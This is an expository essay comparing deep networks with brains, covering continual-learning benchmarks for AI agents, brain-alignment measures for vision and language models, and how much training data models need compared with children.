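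Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves and learning what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost them when the session ended. He doubted that written instructions could make up for this. He compared them to a saxophone course in which each student leaves after one mistake and the next has to play from notes on what went wrong. Summaries also leave things out. The coding program Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session omitted the reason for it.

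Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. After that, he expected the value of AI to jump suddenly, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned.

In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel discussed the large sums that AI companies spend training models to use particular programs, such as web browsers and Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But advance training and good records may together be enough for much of the work.

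In the form of the argument from difference, the missing mechanism is learning that lasts, the capability is improvement over months, and the work is most white-collar jobs. Whether the mechanism is really missing depends on whether one looks at the network or the whole product. *Continual Learning Exam* expresses the distinction as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes and files, and e for new experience. U is the procedure that turns the old θ and s into the new ones, θ′ and s′. In most products today, only s changes. The question is how much a system can improve that way.

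### Learning without changing the weights

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured this on six tasks, each a series of problems with hidden regularities. In one, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names, and halfway through, the names change. The researchers ran every system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on each problem, and calculated

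gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its context (the text that it can draw on at once). Five ways of keeping experience had the following results with another model, GPT-5.4:

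| Method | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, a coding program that condenses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model writes itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that leaving everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. A common failure was that a system reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback. The best system clearly learned in sales forecasting but hardly at all in poker or in an unfamiliar codebase. A gain of 25% doesn't mean a system learned a quarter of what a person would, because the formula compares scores with the maximum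 possible, which an experienced person might not reach either.

Months of work also produce more text than fits into a context, which usually holds around a million tokens at most. The system then has to search its records and put the relevant parts into the context. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with records that run to 115 million tokens, taken from an AI agent's work on customized websites, including an online shop and an office help desk. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as clicking or running code.) The test has 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, for example about the steps of a routine task or a recurring fault.

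The best model answered only 14.1% of questions without the records, on a version of the test that left out questions based on a false assumption. With the records, the strongest conventional retrieval system scored 48.5%, an ordinary coding agent that searched the records as files scored 69.3%, and a version of the agent adapted to the job scored 72.5%. The ordinary agent took about three minutes per question.

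Good records can therefore supply much of what a colleague would know about a workplace, but a model that finds the right record can still answer incorrectly. When Wu and colleagues gave a small model exactly the records that contained the answers, it answered 90% of questions correctly overall but only 52% of those about recurring pitfalls.

A worker also has to use such knowledge to do better work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with half an hour for each. They either kept their files and conversation from one problem to the next or started afresh. After a quarter of the time, solutions from the agents that kept their memory scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead was 1.2 points.

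Memory helped the agents reach a good solution sooner, but it rarely led to a better one. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better, by 7.6 points, while the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, finished slightly worse. In another experiment on one series, the agents received only written summaries of earlier lessons, and relevant summaries were not reliably more useful than summaries from an unrelated series. Some very specific lessons kept an agent using an inferior method. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

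*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes to an older version, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 48% of assignments when it received feedback and a second try after a failure, and completed 23% of the tasks.

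The 48% figure makes the later assignments look harder than they were, because one failure ends the task and all the remaining assignments count as failed. The system passed 66% to 85% of the later assignments it reached, depending on the stage, though the tasks that lasted that long were probably the easier ones. The results also don't show how much the system learned, because the test didn't compare it with a system whose memory was wiped between tasks.

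The software around a model greatly affects its performance. The same six models averaged 28% in one agent program and 17% in another. *SCLATE* (2026) reports that models also differ widely in how they use the same memory. An employer would therefore have to test the model, the program and the memory together.

### Learning by changing the weights

Periodic retraining is the established way to add to what a model knows. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024 that developers do not have to start from scratch. The researchers continued training an existing model on new text, mixed in a small share of the old text and adjusted the learning rate. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on all the text together. The share of old text was 5% when the new text was similar to the old and 25% when it was in another language. Mixing in old text protected the old knowledge, as replay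 does in the theory of complementary learning systems. But retraining happens on the developer's schedule, and it doesn't normally include what one customer's assistant learned last week.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to update weights during use. In test-time training, a model predicts each next token as it reads a text and immediately adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error. It compresses what it reads into those weights instead of keeping every key and value. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported that a model of this kind with three billion weights benefited from longer texts as much as an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. However, it was much worse at recovering a single detail from a long text, a task for which exact keys and values are useful.

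Google researchers introduced a related idea, Nested Learning, in November 2025. Their model, Hope, has groups of weights that change at different speeds, somewhat like the brain's fast and slow systems. It predicted text better than a transformer of similar size. We can't infer much from either result about learning over months of work, because both come from fairly small models and mostly concern predicting language and using long texts.

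Experiments that teach a model new facts are more relevant to an assistant that has to learn over time. Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage, then train on that material. The model scored 47% on questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

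Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced this kind of forgetting. They added new facts to a model and tested its general knowledge. Training all the weights cut its score by 89%, and training a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Updating only the few memory slots that the new facts used most cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The method works for much the same reason as sparse firing in the hippocampus, since memories that share fewer connections interfere less.

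These results make it likely that deep networks are capable of lasting learning in principle. It is still unclear whether such learning makes them better at a job, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, and all the systems in *Continual Learning Exam* had fixed weights.

### What a machine can pick up at work

Patel's video editor learns several kinds of things in six months. Some are facts, such as names, house rules and file locations. Searchable records are already a usable substitute for remembering these, provided someone checks the results. Others are routines, which an agent can save as scripts and reuse, as the faster starts in Qin and colleagues' experiment illustrate. General editing skill can come from the developer's next round of training if enough customers need it.

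No method has yet been shown to replace the judgement that grows with experience. An editor learns which lessons from one episode apply to the next, when an old rule has stopped working, and what the employer likes but can't put into words. Today's agents often fail at the first two even when given the relevant experience. They would have to infer the employer's unstated preferences from many corrections over a long time, and the available tests are too short to tell whether they could. *MetaClaw* (2026), one part of which gives the agent feedback on each previous answer, is long for such a test, but it covers only 44 simulated workdays.

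However, an employer doesn't need a model that improves if it is good enough from the start. If a new employee's work rises from 50 points to 80 over a year and a model's stays at 85, the model is better throughout. Patel himself accepts that a model may start above the average person at many tasks. But general training can't teach a model what only one employer or client knows. The lack of lasting learning is therefore a serious obstacle in jobs that depend on unwritten local knowledge, such as managing a long-standing client, but a minor one in jobs where each task comes with all the information needed, such as translating a patent.

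## Whether networks and brains form the same internal representations

Deep networks and brains have different units, learning rules and memories, but they could still represent the world in similar ways. Each responds to a picture or a sentence with a pattern of activity, which researchers call its representation of that input. Two systems have similar representations if they treat the same things as alike, for example if both respond to a wolf much as they do to a dog but quite differently to a lorry. If networks represented things as brains do, we could expect them to handle unfamiliar cases more like people do.

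### How to measure brain alignment

An artificial unit rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers look for a weighted sum of many units that predicts each neuron's activity. Brain alignment is the accuracy of these predictions on new inputs.

Suppose a network has two units, with outputs u₁ and u₂, and an electrode records how many spikes per second a monkey's neuron fires as the monkey looks at pictures. The researcher uses three pictures to find the numbers a, b and c in

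predicted rate = a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c

and gets a = 10, b = 4 and c = 2. Three other pictures then test the formula:

| Picture | Use | u₁ | u₂ | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | fitting | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Car | fitting | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Face | fitting | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Bear | test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 11 |
| Plane | test | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Apple | test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

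The perfect fit for the first three pictures is not evidence for the formula, because three adjustable numbers can match any three rates here. For the test pictures, the correlation between predicted and actual rates is 0.68, which squares to 0.46, so the formula accounts for 46% of the variation in the neuron's response.

Studies of language usually rely on fMRI, a brain scan that measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Carina Kauf and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind for each voxel on 80% of their sentences and tested it on the other 20%, repeating the process five times with a different fifth held out each time. Many studies also divide the result by an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

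*Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* correctly objects that there is no evidence for a linear relationship between artificial units and neurons. But a flexible enough formula, given enough data, could predict the neurons' responses from the raw pixels without using the network at all. A weighted sum is too simple to do much of that computation itself, so its accuracy depends more on the network. However, a network can still get a low score if it contains the right information in a form that the sum can't extract.

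### The hypothesis that good models converge

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used this method on inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system important for recognizing objects. Their network had learned only to sort pictures into categories, yet weighted sums of its units' outputs accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) point out in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that such a network predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained from the start to predict them. Many neuroscientists concluded that the need to recognize objects had shaped both systems in the same way. If so, engineers who built better image classifiers would also be building better models of the brain.

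*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, regardless of their architecture or whether they learn from pictures or text. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for a network that can do many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best one.

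They measured similarity by comparing neighbours. For each picture in a collection, they found the ten others that network A represents most similarly to it, did the same for network B, and counted how many pictures were on both lists. If the average is four out of ten, the score is 40%. With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 1%.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar internal representations than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia for the vision models and the pictures' captions for the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar.

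Some popular measures of similarity, which compare all the inputs at once, give higher scores to larger networks even if the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined this weakness in detail. If two unrelated networks have d units each, all varying independently and by the same amount, linear CKA, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, gives a score of about d/(n + d) on n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.09 for networks of 100 units and 0.5 for networks of 1,000 units.

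Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and varied only by chance, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

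Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a car. They repeated the whole comparison many times with shuffled pairs, and counted a similarity as real only if it exceeded the resulting scores. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall measures disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

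A more practical test is to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned conversion between them, and see whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that this succeeded for several pairs of models that predict how an environment will change, and that the combined models could still plan. The paper also found that architecture limits the convergence. Success in this test is better evidence than a similarity score, because it shows that one network can use another's representation.

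Researchers disagree about how much these findings prove. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as representations grow. Networks still agree on near neighbours after a correction for chance, so the agreement isn't all coincidence. But networks also share much of their training data, which consists of photographs people chose to take and text they chose to write. Their agreement may therefore reflect human habits of description as much as the structure of the world.

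Neural networks could form representations similar to each other's without forming ones similar to the brain's. Huh and colleagues suggest that the brain's should be similar too, since brains and machines both have to find the structure behind images, sounds and words. Researchers have tested this directly for vision.

### Better vision models became less like the monkey brain

Brain-Score is a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural activity and behaviour from dozens of experiments. Linsley and colleagues compared its entries' accuracy on ImageNet photographs with how well they predicted neurons in IT cortex. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks also predicted the neurons better, reaching about half of the variation in their responses. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

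Brain-Score accepts networks from anyone, often with little information about how they were trained, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis on several hundred models from a standard library. They compared the models with neural recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images, and measured accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet, for which five people had spent a year establishing human accuracy. Of the models, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. Alignment again rose with accuracy at first and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 model more accurate than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

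Among the less accurate vision models, those with more training data or higher accuracy tended to resemble the inferior temporal (IT) cortex more closely. None of the factors examined, including size, architecture and variety of training data, explained why some of the more accurate models resembled it more than others. Simply enlarging today's vision models is therefore unlikely to make them more like IT cortex.

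To see what the networks relied on instead, Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help them recognize the object. They compared the resulting maps with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The closest network matched about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched less. Some networks relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

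The comparison is limited because the turning point comes from the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy, not from the average model. Every model in the library had also received final training on ImageNet, which may affect alignment. Huh and colleagues found that the same kind of final training made CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and captions together, less similar to language models. A version of EVA-02 without that final training might be closer to the brain or further away.

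The loss of alignment is not inherent in deep networks either. Linsley and colleagues describe a method called harmonization, which adds to ordinary training the goal of basing decisions on the same parts of the picture as people do. Harmonized networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better, though their training used human highlighting and no neural recordings. These networks can therefore learn human-like strategies, but training for accuracy alone no longer produces them.

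If Huh and colleagues are right about vision models, the most capable ones are developing increasingly similar internal representations. The most accurate ones are also becoming less like the monkey brain. Both can be true if the models are converging on representations that differ from the brain's.

### Predicting in the other direction

A high alignment score can hide large differences, because it measures only whether the network contains what the neurons represent. Suppose a network has four units with activities u₁ to u₄, and a brain has two neurons with activities u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. The units predict both neurons perfectly, so the alignment score is 100%. Half the sum of the neurons' activities gives u₁ and half their difference gives u₂, but the neurons can't predict u₃ and u₄ if those units respond to unrelated features of the background. Half of the network would then have no counterpart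 in the brain.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, ran this second test on recordings from the IT cortex of macaques. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

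In the preprint, the models that did well on the usual test accounted for about 50% of the variation in the neurons, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units much less well. Noisy recordings from a small sample of neurons are an unlikely explanation, because predictions of one monkey's neurons from another's worked equally well in both directions. The features missing from IT cortex could still exist elsewhere in the brain.

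Network units whose responses could be predicted from neural activity were also better predictors of human behavior. The other units may still help the network recognize objects, but in ways that people don't appear to use.

Other experiments show that a good prediction can reveal little about mechanism. A team that included Adrien Doerig found that language models can predict how the human brain responds to pictures, according to AlphaGalileo's *Nature Machine Intelligence” Study* (2025). Findings like this had led some researchers to suggest that human vision is organized partly by language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested that idea by showing the same 1,000 pictures to four people and six macaques. Language models predicted responses in the visual cortex of both species in a markedly similar pattern, even though macaques have no language. The models presumably succeed because captions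 and visual cortex both reflect which objects are in the picture.

*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks can predict the spiking of neurons in that region, but that standard versions of these networks use later sounds to interpret earlier ones. They also lack the cortex's feedback connections.

Some networks develop units that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, as some regions of the human brain do. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found that these units lack the stable response patterns of the human regions, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how those regions respond.

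### Language models and the brain

Early comparisons suggested that larger language models are more like the brain. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between a model's alignment with the brain and the logarithm of its size. But the gains could be small. A version of the model LLaMA with 13 billion weights scored 0.220 for alignment, and one with 33 billion scored 0.227. Extra training to follow instructions raised the smaller model's score slightly more, to 0.229.

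*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger language models predicted brain activity better only up to about three billion weights. Nine people listened to stories during fMRI, and models from three families were given the transcripts. In the Qwen family, models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights predicted brain activity equally well, while one with 1.5 billion was clearly worse. Beyond a certain point, the quantity of training text seems to matter even less than model size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, cites work by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues in which models came close to their maximum alignment with the brain after training on 100 million words, about as many as a child might plausibly encounter. Training on billions more words improved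 the models' predictions of text but not of brain activity.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found no such limit in a set of models that differed only in size. It measured how long after a person heard a word their brain activity best matched each layer. Later layers tended to match later brain activity, and this ordering was clearer in larger models. Two differences in method may explain the disagreement. fMRI takes about two seconds per image, which is too slow to show the order of events within a word. Oota and colleagues also gave their models at most 20 words of preceding text, so large models had little chance to benefit from being better at processing long passages.

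A larger model can also score better simply because it usually has more units in each layer, which gives the weighted sum more inputs. In one study that López-Cardona and colleagues review, researchers tested this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design. After they removed everything an untrained model could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the studies as a whole support convergence between models and brains. That seems too generous, given how much of the apparent effect of size may come from the method.

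It is also unclear which aspects of language the model and the brain represent in the same way. Kauf and colleagues gave a model altered versions of sentences and used its activity to predict the brain's response to the originals. The accuracy of the predictions depended most on the meanings of the words and less on sentence structure. A model could therefore predict brain responses well without processing grammar as the brain does.

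Averaging over the whole brain can also hide similarities. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made versions of three language models specialized for each of six areas, such as numbers, space and social life, sometimes only by instructing the model to concentrate on the topic. Each version tended to predict activity in the brain regions associated with its own topic better than the other versions did, while alignment averaged over the whole brain barely changed. The effect was in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, and statistically significant in 12. Training on text alone evidently gives a model some information that resembles activity well outside the brain's language areas.

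Similarly, *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found that larger and more creative models had internal representations more similar to activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions associated with imagination. The relation held before the model began its answer and weakened afterwards. It was absent for an uncreative task and for brain regions that control movement.

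All these results are correlations. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, warns that such methods cannot establish causes on their own and calls for experiments that can. To find out whether a model needs its resemblance to the brain, researchers have to remove the resemblance and see how that affects the model.

### What happens without the resemblance

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, continued training three fairly small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with one billion weights. They aimed to make each model's internal activity useless for predicting brain activity while keeping the model good at predicting words. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme, and trained the models on the same text. An added component predicted the recordings from the model's activity, and training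 adjusted the model to make those predictions fail.

Further training of this kind might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva trained a control model the same way but with the brain images in shuffled order. They kept only pairs in which the altered model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control but predicted words about equally well. They then compared the models in each pair on more than 200 data sets that test knowledge of language, such as which noun a pronoun refers to.

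The models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results were inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the alignment. In a further experiment, models trained to predict the brain better did better than the controls in every setting, and usually better than the original models.

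Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a good command of language. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for linguistic tasks. When people read, activity in their language areas depends on the meaning and grammar of the text, so training a model to hide everything related to that activity will tend to hide meaning and grammar as well.

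The tests also measured only how easily a simple classifier could read linguistic facts from a model's internal activity. The models did not have to write or answer anything, and a model may still use information that has become harder to read. The altered models predicted words in the stories about as well as the controls, although they had lost much of their alignment.

Oota and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they compressed models by storing the weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. Compression made information about grammar and the links between sentences harder to read from the models, but most methods left brain alignment almost unchanged. Alignment evidently doesn't guarantee linguistic skill, even if some alignment is necessary for it.

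The argument from difference assumes that cognitive work requires brain-like representations and that networks lack them. The first assumption fails for recognizing objects in photographs, because models match or exceed human accuracy on ImageNet without closely resembling IT cortex. In language, some shared structure may well be necessary, but the second assumption fails because ordinary training on text already produces that structure without anyone designing it in.

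The difference in vision still matters to employers. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks' unfamiliar strategies may be very valuable for work such as analysing medical images, where useful signs may be ones that people don't notice. But a watermark is as unreliable a cue as the stray pixel in Malhotra's experiment, since images from another source may not have it. Before a network replaces a person, it needs testing on images from the place where it will work, including some without the cues it might be relying on.

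## How much experience and built-in structure each needs

A child can hold a conversation after hearing a few tens of millions of words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. This suggests that people have far greater sample efficiency, meaning they need much less experience to reach a given level of skill. But a learner that needed a great deal of experience to become competent may still pick up new tasks from very little. An employer who takes on a graduate or a language model mostly cares how quickly each learns the new task.

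### Words heard and words read

The usual figure for a child, 100 million words by early adolescence, comes from the organizers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organizers rounded up. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects estimates of 6 to 60 million for the first five years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of about 350 million by college age.

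*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that two 2024 language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were trained on 15.6 trillion and 18 trillion tokens respectively. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, but many leading developers don't publish a figure. At a typical rate for English of three words to four tokens, Llama 3.1 was trained on about 11.7 trillion words.

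| Person | Words heard or read | Llama 3.1's words for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6 to 60 million | 195,000 to 1.95 million |
| Twelve-year-old | 24 to 84 million | 139,000 to 488,000 |
| Twelve-year-old, rounded up | 100 million | 117,000 |
| College student | 350 million | 33,000 |

The common claim that a large model gets at least 100,000 times as many words as a person is therefore right for a 12-year-old but overstates the ratio for a young adult.

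These ratios compare what each learner receives, which may be much more than it needs. About 17% of Llama 3.1's training text was computer code, and the model learned some law, chemistry and programming that no twelve-year-old knows. Developers also keep adding text because the returns diminish slowly. A common formula for a model's average error L in predicting text is

L = E + B/D^β

Here D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model could avoid because text is not fully predictable, and B and β are constants. If β is 0.3, every doubling of the text removes about 19% of the remaining avoidable error. Increasing the text from 100 million words to 10 trillion removes about 97%.

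The comparison also omits most of a child's experience. A toddler hears "cup" while holding one, sees where the speaker is looking, and can ask for another drink and find out whether the request worked. A model trained only on text gets none of this. But a model can go through its text repeatedly, while a child hears each sentence once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the 2026 BabyLM rules, which allow a model with a collection of 100 million words to process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

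### Models trained on child-sized data

BabyLM measures how much a network can learn from the amount of language a child gets. One of its main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score roughly 90%.

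That is close, but the models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking can run" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", although "is" comes first. Children learn to do this. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, models tended to follow the order of the words instead of the structure of the sentence. In another, models did hardly better than chance on questions, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor prove the theory that children need an innate grammar.

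Progress has slowed in the 100-million-word track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in that track beat the previous year's winner. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) quotes an early leaderboard for the fourth competition, from May 2026, on which the best score on English BLiMP was 80.75%, though the results were not final.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning. This ability lets a large model pick up a task from a handful of examples, so it matters more for most work than a few points on a grammar test. Their paper cites earlier work in which the attention mechanism behind it, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So far, networks have acquired in-context learning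 only from around twenty or more times as much language as a child hears.

Video from a camera on a child's head can supply some of what text leaves out. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of such video, recorded by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to represent a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similarly, and mismatched frames and words differently. When tested on 22 words, it picked the matching picture from a set of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pictures with captions, got 67%. On clean pictures of objects that the child's camera had not recorded, Vong's network was right only about 35% of the time.

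Vong's network had no built-in knowledge of language and was trained on about 1% of the child's waking life, so some common nouns can evidently be learned from very little data. Sentences and general knowledge are harder. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of such videos, without the pictures. With 2.8 million tokens from 20 families, a small GPT-2 model scored 67% on a simple grammar test but stayed at 50%, the level of guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge. The missing pictures may partly explain that failure.

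### Why children speed up

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. This example comes from Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, which measured the change in 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

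age^κ

If κ is 1, each word a child hears counts as much as the one before, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds that a given word is in their vocabulary. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A word with a 0.1% chance of being in the child's vocabulary at 12 months would have a 61% chance at 24 months, compared with 0.2% if κ were 1.

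Small GPT-2 models trained on speech to children had a κ of about 1, meaning they kept learning but did not get better at learning. Frank proposes this lack of improvement as one explanation for the data gap. Children's memory and processing speed, by contrast, improve as they grow, and they use words they already know to work out new ones.

The evidence comes from parents' reports of what their children say, so it may partly reflect better pronunciation. More importantly, Frank tracked how much better the models predicted individual words as they trained on more speech, which doesn't test in-context learning. In-context learning lets a large model use an unfamiliar word correctly as soon as it has read a definition. Large models do learn to learn in this way, but only after training on far more words than the children heard.

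### Can evolution count as pretraining?

A newborn brain has been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Some researchers therefore argue that a fair comparison would set a model's pretraining against evolution and childhood together. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes animals as the result of two nested processes, with evolution shaping the brain over generations and learning adjusting it within one lifetime. In an artificial network, training has to accomplish what both processes do in animals.

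However, Zador calculates that a genome could not store a finished brain in the way that a file stores a trained network:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
- Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
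- A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without their strengths.

Storing the list would take about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. The genome couldn't store a large language model either. At 16 bits per weight, the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model need about a thousand times the genome's capacity.

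A genome has room only for a set of rules for growing a brain. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire up any number of cells. Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. Zador gives the example of deer mice, which build burrows typical of their species even when raised by foster parents of another species. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* applies the idea to artificial networks by compressing their weights into a much smaller description. It suggests that the genome's small size may be useful, because it limits evolution to simple wiring patterns that can be reused.

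Evolution can therefore have given people good learning mechanisms, but very little of the specific knowledge a model gets from pretraining. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody has an innate advantage specific to contract law. Any innate advantage in office work has to come from more general abilities, such as a tendency to pay attention to the right things.

Zador goes further and argues that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities. In 2019 he pointed out that networks had nothing like a four-year-old's command of language or reasoning. Transformers have since become very good at both without brain-like wiring, so that part of his case no longer holds. Even then, he didn't think every feature of the brain mattered. He told TechTalks (*What is the difference between artificial neural networks and biological brains*) that artificial units lack dendrites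 but are "probably close enough".

### Built-in rewards

A small genome could still greatly improve learning by specifying what the brain should learn from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. A much smaller steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and rewards. In a related 2016 proposal, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, suggested that different parts of the brain have different training goals, which change as a child develops. Most language models instead spend the bulk of their training on one simple goal, predicting the next token.

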